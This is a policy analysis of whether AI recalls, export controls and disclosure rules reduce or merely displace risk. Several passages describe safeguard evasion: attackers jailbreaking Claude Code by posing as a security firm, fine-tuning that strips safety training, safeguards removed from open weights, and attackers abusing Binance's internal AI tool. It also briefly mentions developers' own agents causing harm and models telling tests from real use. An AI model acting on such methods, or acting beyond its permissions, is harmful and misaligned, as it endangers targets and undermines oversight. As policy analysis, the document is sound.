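# Whether recalls, export controls and disclosure rules reduce AI risk or move it, and whether to govern model releases or deployed capabilities

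## Releases, deployed capabilities and the two ways a rule can move risk

Governments and companies try to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI) by withdrawing models, restricting exports, obliging developers to publish test results, or requiring licences. Each of these measures usually covers something narrower than the danger that prompted it. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Competing models stayed available, and by Anthropic's account some of them could do what had worried the government. Such an order may lower the total risk, or it may shift the risk, or the burden of avoiding it, elsewhere.

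### Models and deployed systems

A model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to answer requests. What it has learned is stored in a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

Almost everyone who uses an AI model uses it as part of a larger system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and links to other applications. People often treat the two names as one. Some of the added parts make the system more capable, such as scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan ahead and act on the outside world. Others are safeguards, which block or detect harmful use. A common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI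 system that screens requests and answers. Users can sometimes get past safeguards by wording a request in an unusual way, which is called a jailbreak.

A deployed system is a model in use, together with its tools, safeguards, instructions, computing budget and users. Its deployed capability is what it can do in use. This may exceed what the developer saw in tests before release, partly because of improvements that do not come from the base model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements non-model gains in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*.

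Safeguards can also make a deployed system less capable than its underlying model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two systems built on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Fable 5 offers attackers nothing unique. If that is right, a rule that treats the two alike because they share weights will be too strict on Fable 5 or too lax on Mythos 5.

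### The range of release options

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether, when, to whom and in what form to make a model available outside the company. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, instead of just open and closed. It also describes a tension between concentrating power and reducing risk along the whole range. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels. Four options are enough to show who can still change or withdraw a model.

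| Option | Who can use the model | Who can still change or withdraw it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and systems | The developer | Google's Flamingo |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the developer picks | The developer, partner by partner | Mythos 5 |
| General hosted access | Anyone who can open an account | The developer and any other company that hosts the model, for all of their users at once | Fable 5 |
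| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Each holder can change their own copy; nobody can withdraw them all | DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 |

A company can use a model internally without ever releasing it. Bengio and colleagues count this as deployment, but a rule that takes effect only at release does not cover it. The European Union's AI Act does, with narrow exceptions, although *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that nobody has worked out in detail what the Act requires for a system used only within the company that developed it.

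Developers can also move a model along the range. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic at first judged Mythos-class models too dangerous to release, then made one generally available once it had confidence in new guardrails. Anthropic can also restrict access again, as long as the weights stay on servers that it or its business partners control.

With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can monitor requests, add a safeguard for every user at once, or switch the model off. Customers also reach Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so more than one company may be able to switch it off.

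Hosting a model does not by itself keep its safeguards in place, however, because some providers let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undermine the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. In such a case, the provider at least has the means to notice the tampering and close the service.

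With open weights, nobody has those means. Websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that safeguards outside the model are trivial to disable. Fine-tuning can strip out the ones inside, and people have already made thousands of modified text models to remove safeguards.

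The same freedom has large benefits. Researchers can study an open-weight model closely, a hospital or a ministry can keep sensitive data on its own machines, and groups with little money can adapt a model they couldn't afford to train.

The effect of any rule on hosted models depends heavily on how far open models trail them, because that gap determines how good a substitute a blocked user can download. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Benchmarks are a rough guide to practical use, so the gap on a particular dangerous task could be wider or narrower.

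### Recalls, export controls and disclosure rules

A **recall** withdraws a model that is already in use, by order or by the developer's choice. Whoever hosts the model has to stop offering it, which cuts off everyone who uses it through that host, but people who already have the weights can keep running it.

An **export control** forbids a supplier to transfer an item, such as a chip, a file of weights or access to a hosted model, to a foreign country or a foreign person without a licence. It also binds those who pass the item on. The Commerce Department's letter lifting the June order, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), freed Anthropic from needing a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" and for "deemed" exports and reexports. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A deemed export happens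 when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so an export control could bar some of Anthropic's employees from using its models.

A **disclosure rule** requires a developer to publish information, such as test results, safety plans and serious incidents, or report it to an authority. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. A disclosure rule binds only the developer and doesn't take a model or capability away from anyone. It can affect harm only through what regulators, customers, rivals or the developer's own managers do with the information.

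A rule's legal label does not always match its effect. The June order was legally an export control, but it worked as a recall because Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) refers to "recalling" a commercial model.

### Displacement of harm and displacement of burden

A common complaint about such rules is that they only move friction, meaning the cost, delay or difficulty a rule adds for attackers, developers, ordinary users or defenders. Because friction can fall on any of these groups, the complaint can mean two different things.

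Attackers may get around a rule. **Displacement of harm** is the part of the blocked harm that reappears by another route, through another actor, in another place or at a later time. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, someone who wants to misuse a company's hosted model must first find a jailbreak. As downloadable models catch up, that person may use one of those instead, and the safeguards on the hosted model then protect nobody from them. This is a forecast, and the paper does not measure how many misusers would switch.

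The complaint may instead refer to **displacement of burden**, where a rule burdens people other than those it was aimed at. To get the June order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that had prompted the order. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A safeguard meant to stop attackers can therefore also hinder programmers fixing ordinary bugs. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) makes the general point that a measure restricting offensive capabilities may degrade useful ones too.

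A rule may prevent little harm or may burden blameless users, and either problem can occur without the other. If attackers have no good substitute, a recall may prevent a great deal of harm and still burden blameless users heavily. An export control that smugglers easily evade may prevent almost no harm while placing almost no burden on ordinary customers. The burden on users can also lead to harm, for instance when a software maintainer loses the tool that would have found a flaw before a criminal did.

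Writers on AI policy often conflate moving harm with moving burden. Gomes makes a claim about harm in arguing that restrictions on open-weight models push activity towards informal channels and unsupervised foreign providers. Gomes also argues that the restrictions leave poorer countries dependent on foreign cloud companies, since only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. This second claim concerns burden, and it would hold even if no attackers changed their behaviour.

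Whipple's 1985 article on health and safety regulation, *Redistributing Risk*, described rules that only shift a danger between technologies or between the people who bear it. One example was the pesticide EDB, whose leading alternatives had been studied less and were perhaps no safer. Graham and Wiener later used the term "countervailing risks" for the new dangers that a protective policy may itself introduce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI. It counts a measure as mitigation only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which excludes measures that merely transfer a risk.

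In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that regulation pushes risk from regulated fields to unregulated ones, from visible actors to opaque ones, and from central infrastructure to scattered infrastructure. Paz reasons from the general theory of complex systems and offers no measurements, so how often blocked harm comes back remains unclear from the paper.

Criminologists have measured displacement, in which crime shifts in response to a preventive measure. *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion*, by Guerette, distinguishes shifts in place, time, target, tactic and type of offence, and notes that some criminologists add a change of offender. Criminologists also look for the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which a measure reduces crime beyond the places or people it targeted. A 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing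 summarises, found displacement in 26% of the instances where evaluators had looked for it, and diffusion in 27%.

These figures count against the assumption that blocked harm always reappears. Whipple also thought that many and perhaps most safety measures work without any conspicuous shift of risk. But the figures should not be used as an estimate for AI, because a burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood, whereas a person who loses one model may need only a few minutes to download another.

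### Two disputes

Much of the disagreement over these instruments is about whether the risk is concentrated or spread. Those who see it as concentrated point out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, that only a few companies can do it, and that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters. On this view, a rule that binds those few companies covers most of the risk. Those who see the risk as spread look at who can obtain a capability once it exists. Gomes takes this view, as do Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot stop the spread of the most advanced AI through export controls.

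The disagreement extends to the test for when a government should step in. A Tech Policy Press analysis of the June order describes two approaches. One is based on marginal risk, which is what a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, and the other starts from the model's own capability. A regulator who uses the marginal test will rarely intervene. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small marginal increases in risk can add up to a large one.

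People also disagree about whether rules should apply to the release decision or to deployed capabilities. Most existing thresholds apply at release or earlier. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, supporters of rules at this stage argue that acting on the model during training and at release can reduce the risk from every later use, especially misuse.

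Ansari would keep the training thresholds as a first screen and add duties that apply when a system runs. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also want rules on systems, companies, agents and cloud providers in addition to rules on models. The Knight essay moves furthest away from regulating models. It argues that harm arises from the way technology, organisations and people interact, and that those who deploy AI should answer for the risks of each use.

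## Listing the actors and the routes to harm

Anyone judging a rule needs a list of the possible routes to harm, whether the rule applies when a model is released or when people use it. A route to harm is a path from an actor, through an AI system, to damage. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 dealt with one route, in which outsiders misuse a hosted model. A regulator who considers only that route cannot tell whether the same harm could arrive by another.

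### What to record for each route

Each entry needs the actor, the system used, who could stop it, and the nearest substitute.

The actor is whoever sets the harm in motion. This is often a criminal or a spy, but it can also be a careless company or an AI agent that does something nobody asked for. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as running programs or sending messages.

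The system is everything that is deployed, including the model, safeguards and tools. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model but need separate entries because their safeguards differ.

To stop a harm, an actor must be able to notice it and intervene. A government can seldom do either directly, so it has to act through a company that can.

The nearest substitute is what the actor would turn to after losing the system. It depends on the task, and may be a hired hacker or ordinary software instead of another model. Each substitute listed also needs a date, because a new release can change which one is nearest within weeks.

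An entry should be split if it covers two groups that would have different answers. For example, a teenager and an intelligence service can misuse the same hosted model, but only the service is likely to have the money to run a very large open-weight model on its own machines.

| Route | System used | Who could stop it | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse a hosted model | A model on the provider's servers, often after a jailbreak or a false story about the purpose | The provider, and any cloud company that also hosts the model | A rival's hosted model, or an open-weight model some months behind |
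| Outsiders run open weights | A downloaded copy, often without its safeguards | The developer, but only before release; afterwards, perhaps a company that rents out the computers | Another open-weight model |
| States attack or spy | Hosted models, open weights, or models that the state builds or steals | The provider, if the model is hosted; otherwise mainly the targets | A domestic model, or more human staff |
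| Builders make unsafe systems on top of a model | Another company's model, with the builder's own tools, data and permissions | The builder, or the model's provider by closing the account | A different provider's model in the same product |
| Attackers turn an organisation's own AI tools against it | The victim's internal tool, with whatever access the victim gave it | The victim, and sometimes the tool's supplier | Stolen passwords and other software on the victim's network |
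| A developer's own agents cause harm | A model in internal use or testing, possibly unreleased | The developer | None, as no attacker is looking for one, but other developers run similar agents |

Who can stop the harm depends largely on the route. A recall can stop misuse of a hosted model but not of downloaded copies. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover a developer's own agents, although OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents with such agents in 2026. It also comes too early to cover the cheap additions that builders make later.

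### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 technology firms, financial institutions, chemical companies and government bodies. Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-backed group was responsible. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) summarises the company's findings. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and that human operators stepped in at only four to six decision points in each cycle of the operation. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a reputable security company carrying out authorised tests.

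The actor was a state using a hosted model, and Anthropic was in a position to stop it. The group also had a substitute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research group that measures AI progress, put open models only about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025. The group still used an American company's product, on servers where that company could watch it. Perhaps the better tool was worth the risk of detection, in which case withdrawing it would have hindered the group. But one case is weak evidence, and attackers who ran open weights on their own machines would have left no record for a provider to find.

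Some entries will have gaps. Two cryptocurrency thefts in April 2026 netted almost $600 million, and the Miami Herald reported that the attackers, widely believed to be linked to North Korea, appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design the attacks. An investigator at TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, inferred the use of AI from a leap in sophistication. A regulator would have reason to worry about this route but could not tell from that evidence which model's withdrawal would have hindered the thieves.

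### The Binance theft of 2026

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using an AI tool that belonged to the exchange. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) attributes the theft to North Koreans and calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency history.

Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the company's own account:

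- In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a fake version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and his colleagues did.
- In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a real job site. At the end of the second interview the engineer downloaded an "assignment" onto his work computer, and it installed malware that his security software did not detect.
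- On October 20 the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through the tool they compromised the machines of two more employees. One was the engineer from June, whose computer held a token for deploying software.
- On October 29 they used the stolen credentials to run a malicious program. Binance's wallets then sent cryptocurrency to addresses the attackers controlled, in a burst of transfers that lasted about four minutes.

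AI was involved in one step of the attack. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. It is therefore hard to judge how much risk the tool added. Without it, the attackers might have found another way from one computer to the next or got stuck.

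If a recall had withdrawn the model behind Binance's tool, Binance could have replaced it with another model that had the same access. Binance controlled the measures that bear on this route, and after the theft it rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The case also belongs under two entries, because the attackers were apparently working for a state and the system was the victim's own, so counting incidents will not show how many routes a rule has to cover.

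### Whom experts hold responsible

A regulator also has to decide which of the actors who could block a route to harm should have a duty to do so. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 272 experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 for responsibility and for vulnerability on each of 24 risks.

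| Actor | Typical median for responsibility | Typical median for vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | not summarised |
| People affected by AI who may not use it | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| Companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data | not summarised | 2 |

The experts also rated AI users as highly or extremely vulnerable, but gave them moderate responsibility at most. So the people most exposed to the risk are not those best placed to reduce it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage while others share the benefit.

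The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a developer may get a high rating because it ought to act, even on a route where it no longer can, as with weights that people have already downloaded. The seven roles also don't list attackers separately. The survey can help a regulator decide who should carry a duty, but the regulator still has to work out whether that actor could do anything about the harm on each route.

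The experts expected action to help. They estimated a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, if governments and companies carried on as before. With "pragmatic" mitigation, their estimate fell to 12%. The survey deliberately left "pragmatic" undefined, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies, and the nine-point drop cannot be attributed to any one policy.

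### Concentrated risk and spread risk

Several experts in the survey wanted to focus the effort "upstream", on the developers. This fits the view that risk is concentrated in the few companies able to train a leading model, which depend on a few chip factories. The most dangerous abilities also appear in those companies' models first. Before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, no model had completed the UK government's simulated attack on a corporate network. A rule that binds these companies can therefore take effect before the harm occurs.

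Those who see the risk as widely spread reply that an order naming one company is too narrow even if only a handful of companies pose the risk. Cody points out that the June order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and argues that it therefore did little for national security while cutting off American defenders. He accepts that controls on chip-making equipment have slowed China, but a trained model is a file that someone can send in seconds, unlike a chip, which is a physical object made in one of a few factories. Cheap additions and a very large number of users widen the risk further. The Binance theft also supports this view, since the weak point was a tool inside an ordinary company.

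Cody's comparison with a file is strongest for open weights. Fable 5 was a hosted service whose users never had the weights, so someone would have had to steal them or train a comparable model before the ability could spread as a file does. The June order did not cover a rival's service, though a government could in principle have covered that too.

A third position is that an ability is concentrated for a time and then spreads. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, takes roughly this view. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it says that access to today's controlled capabilities may spread, and describes a "critical window" for strengthening defences. If this is right, both camps are describing the same ability at different times, and a regulator needs to know how long the ability stays concentrated.

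### How fast rivals catch up

AISI's simulated attack, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Cody estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that, in the first comparison, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

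Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a rival with a similar ability, on April 23, less than a month later. It is uncertain how similar the two are. With only ten attempts each, a difference between six and three could easily be chance, though Cooling Tower is some evidence of a real lead. The two models were close on this test, but the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results are much weaker evidence of how either would do against a well-defended company.

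On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In May, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models had trailed in general ability by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capabilities index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate in October 2025 was three months, so there is no sign that the gap is closing, although small changes between such estimates mean little.

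The largest release of the summer was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Tunguz, a technology investor, it came out on July 16, 2026 with open weights and 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Companies, governments and well-funded criminal groups can rent machines with that much memory.

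Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. By contrast, they think nobody used DeepSeek R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. An attacker who loses access to a hosted model can now switch to an open model that can do many of the same tasks.

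Lag estimates also depend on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of difficult tests, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4 months is how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now. A regulator wants to know how long open models will take to reach today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens.

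Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones have biases in both directions. *How far behind are open models?* warns that the first model to cross a threshold may have had a lucky score. If testers run more closed models than open ones, this favours closed models and would make the lag look too long. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, which would make the lag look too short. An estimate of six months is therefore best read as "several months", and a rule should not depend on the exact number.

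### When the lag is long enough to matter

The useful lag depends on whom the rule binds and what remains available to the people it is meant to stop.

| Whom the rule binds | Nearest substitute | Likely head start |
|---|---|---|
| One company with a hosted model | A rival's hosted model | Less than a month, going by the 32-step attack |
| All the leading closed developers | Open weights on rented or owned servers | About four months in general, six to seven in cyber |
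| All the leading closed developers, where the misuser has only a home computer | A model small enough for consumer hardware | Up to a year, by an Epoch AI estimate from August 2025 |

A rule aimed at one company can matter when only that company has the ability in question. Anthropic appears to have been the only company whose model could complete Cooling Tower when AISI ran its tests, but it was not the only one whose model could carry out the 32-step attack once GPT-5.5 was out. A regulator should ask which companies have the ability that caused the alarm, rather than which model ranks first overall.

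A rule that covers every leading closed developer gives defenders more time. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open-weight models lag by six to seven months, the best closed models could complete tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. This estimate is rough because it combines two organisations' tests, and AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the trend. Still, it suggests that the delay is worthwhile if defenders use it.

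Fixing a known flaw and getting users to install the update can take less than six months, but replacing old equipment in a hospital or power station may take longer. Some attacks are already possible. Epoch AI reported on October 29, 2026 that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so no order to a hosting company will remove that ability. Firefox's makers can still shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

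The attacker's patience also matters. A lag of several months may stop someone who wants to act this week and has no other means. The group that robbed Binance had its first foothold in June and took the money at the end of October. A group that plans that far ahead could wait for the next open-weight release.

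## Estimating how much risk a rule would move

Besides knowing where blocked harm could go, a regulator needs a rough idea of how much would go there and how much damage it would do. Most of the numbers will be guesses, but even a rough calculation shows which guesses matter.

### A formula with five terms

The formula below is an illustration drawn up here. It is not an established model, and nobody has tested it against data.

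**Net reduction = s × b × (1 − d × e) − l**

The net reduction is the fraction by which a rule lowers total expected harm, compared with having no rule. Total expected harm is the likelihood of each harm multiplied by its size, added up over all routes.

- **s** is the share of expected harm that comes by the route the rule governs.
- **b** is the fraction of that harm the rule blocks, before anyone reacts.
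- **d** is the fraction of blocked actors who switch to a substitute.
- **e** is how harmful the substitute is in their hands, relative to the original. At 1 it is equally harmful, and above 1 it is worse.
- **l** is the harm added by taking protective uses away, again as a share of the total.

The rule first removes s × b. Displacement of harm brings back a fraction d × e of that by another route. The last term is the part of the displaced burden that turns into harm, as when a software maintainer loses a tool for finding flaws. The formula leaves out burdens that take only time or money, so a regulator has to weigh them separately.

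The table uses invented numbers.

| Case | s | b | d | e | l | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | n/a | 0 | Falls 36% |
| Most switch, to a substitute almost as harmful | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | Falls about 10% |
| Most switch, to a much weaker substitute | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | Falls about 27% |
| Nearly all switch, to an unmonitored substitute | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | Rises about 3% |
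| As in the second case, but defenders lose a useful tool | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | Falls about 5% |

In the second case, the rule blocks 36% of all expected harm, but 72% of that harm comes back. A regulator who ignored switching would overstate the benefit more than threefold. In the fourth case, d × e is 1.08, so more harm comes back than the rule blocked. This could happen if attackers move from a monitored hosted model to a downloaded one.

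The last case shows how much the protective uses can matter. An l of 0.05 halves the benefit of the second case, and an l of about 0.10 would eliminate it.

When l is zero, s and b change only the size of the result, and d × e determines whether the rule helps or hurts.

### Putting numbers to the terms

The share s is hard to estimate because a single harm often has several causes. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses Hurricane Katrina as an example. The broken levee got most of the attention, and a $14.5 billion flood control system followed, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, a regulator could attribute the whole Binance theft to the fake job interview, the malware or the company's own AI tool. The shares of different routes may therefore total more than 1. In that case, adding the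 benefits of separate rules would count some of the harm twice.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating each step of a scenario as if no language models were involved, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review, and then estimating what the models add. This works for fraud or hacking, which have a long record, but less well for scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, because those scenarios can't occur without AI.

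The switching fraction d grows with time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models attackers who find a substitute at a constant average rate. The chance that an attacker has found one after t years is 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate. With Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, the average wait is just over a year. About 38% would have a substitute after six months, 61% after one year and 85% after two. If we use these figures for d in the second case above, the rule's benefit at those dates is 24%, 16% and 8%.

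In Commey's model, each actor searches for a substitute independently. Substitution in a real market would be less smooth, because one new open-weight release can give every actor a substitute in the same week.

Defenders look for substitutes too, so l should count only the protection they cannot replace. Suppose a withdrawn model had been preventing harm equal to 10% of the total, and defenders can replace half of this protection with other tools. Then l is 0.05. At Commey's illustrative rate for defenders, 0.70, they wait an average of 1.43 years for a substitute, longer than attackers do. At that rate, a restriction gives attackers an advantage in access until defenders find substitutes too.

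The extreme case is a state that already has an equally good model. For that state, d and e are both 1, so the rule achieves nothing against it and still causes the loss l. Commey concludes that control is then justified only if the misuse it prevents among other people, plus the reduced chance of an irreversible disaster, outweighs what defenders lose.

Restricting a model can also delay mainly attackers, as intended. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes in eight months on average and attackers take five years. Openly releasing the model would then add about 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders over the first year.

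These results depend on assumed inputs, so they are not forecasts. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 18.3% of them. That share fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the range of each input and rose to 32.3% with wider ranges. The result therefore depended heavily on the ranges the analyst chose.

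The simple formula has the same weakness, so it is more honest to report a range than a single figure. If s is 0.4, b is 0.9 and l is zero, but d could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95 and e anywhere from 0.5 to 1, then the rule's benefit could be anywhere from 27% down to 2%.

### Marginal risk as an estimate of e

The usual way to estimate e is through marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) measures the marginal risk of open models by comparing them with closed models or older technology such as web search. If an attacker could do 100 units of damage with the governed model and 90 with the next best tool, the marginal risk is 10 and e is 0.9. When the marginal risk is small, e is close to 1 and removing the model has little benefit.

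Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

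Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to assess seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies could not by themselves show an increase in risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

They also assessed two risks themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many of these models could run on a phone.

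The judgement on software flaws was made in February 2024, long before GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox. Each estimate of e therefore needs a date, as does each entry in the list of substitutes.

Developers sometimes have better data than outsiders. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before its release in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. Judging by that test alone, e was close to 1, so blocking gpt-oss-120b would have done little.

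A test score does not measure harm, though. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning after release can make an earlier comparison out of date, and that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a new comparison. It also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available, so in many cases nobody has the figures needed to calculate e.

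*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when companies apply this reasoning to themselves. At least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety policies that took rivals' models into account. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase overall risk and OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival.

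In the terms of the formula, such a policy assumes that d × e is close to 1, so that safeguards on one model only send misusers to another. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to hold:

- Misusers have to know about the riskier model. This is questionable, because they may simply use the best-known one.
- They have to be able to switch with little friction. This is probably true in most cases, but moving from a hosted model to an open one can be costly.
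- Using the two models together must give them no extra advantage. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because different models have different strengths.

So a rule can still do some good when a rival's riskier model stays available. The three conditions also apply only to deliberate misuse. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people who use a badly protected model, even if none of them sought one out.

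### Many small margins

Bengio and colleagues warned that small marginal increases in risk can add up. To use invented numbers, suppose a regulator refuses any release that would raise the total risk by more than 5%. Twenty releases that each raise it by 3% would all pass, and together they would raise the total by about 80%.

*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The post acknowledges in a footnote that adding up the risks can overstate the danger, because a second system adds no risk if it would have caused the same disaster as the first.

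One reader replied with a deliberately extreme example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making it safe. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 89% with all three developers and about 86% with two. The third developer therefore adds less than three percentage points of risk, even though catastrophe is very likely either way.

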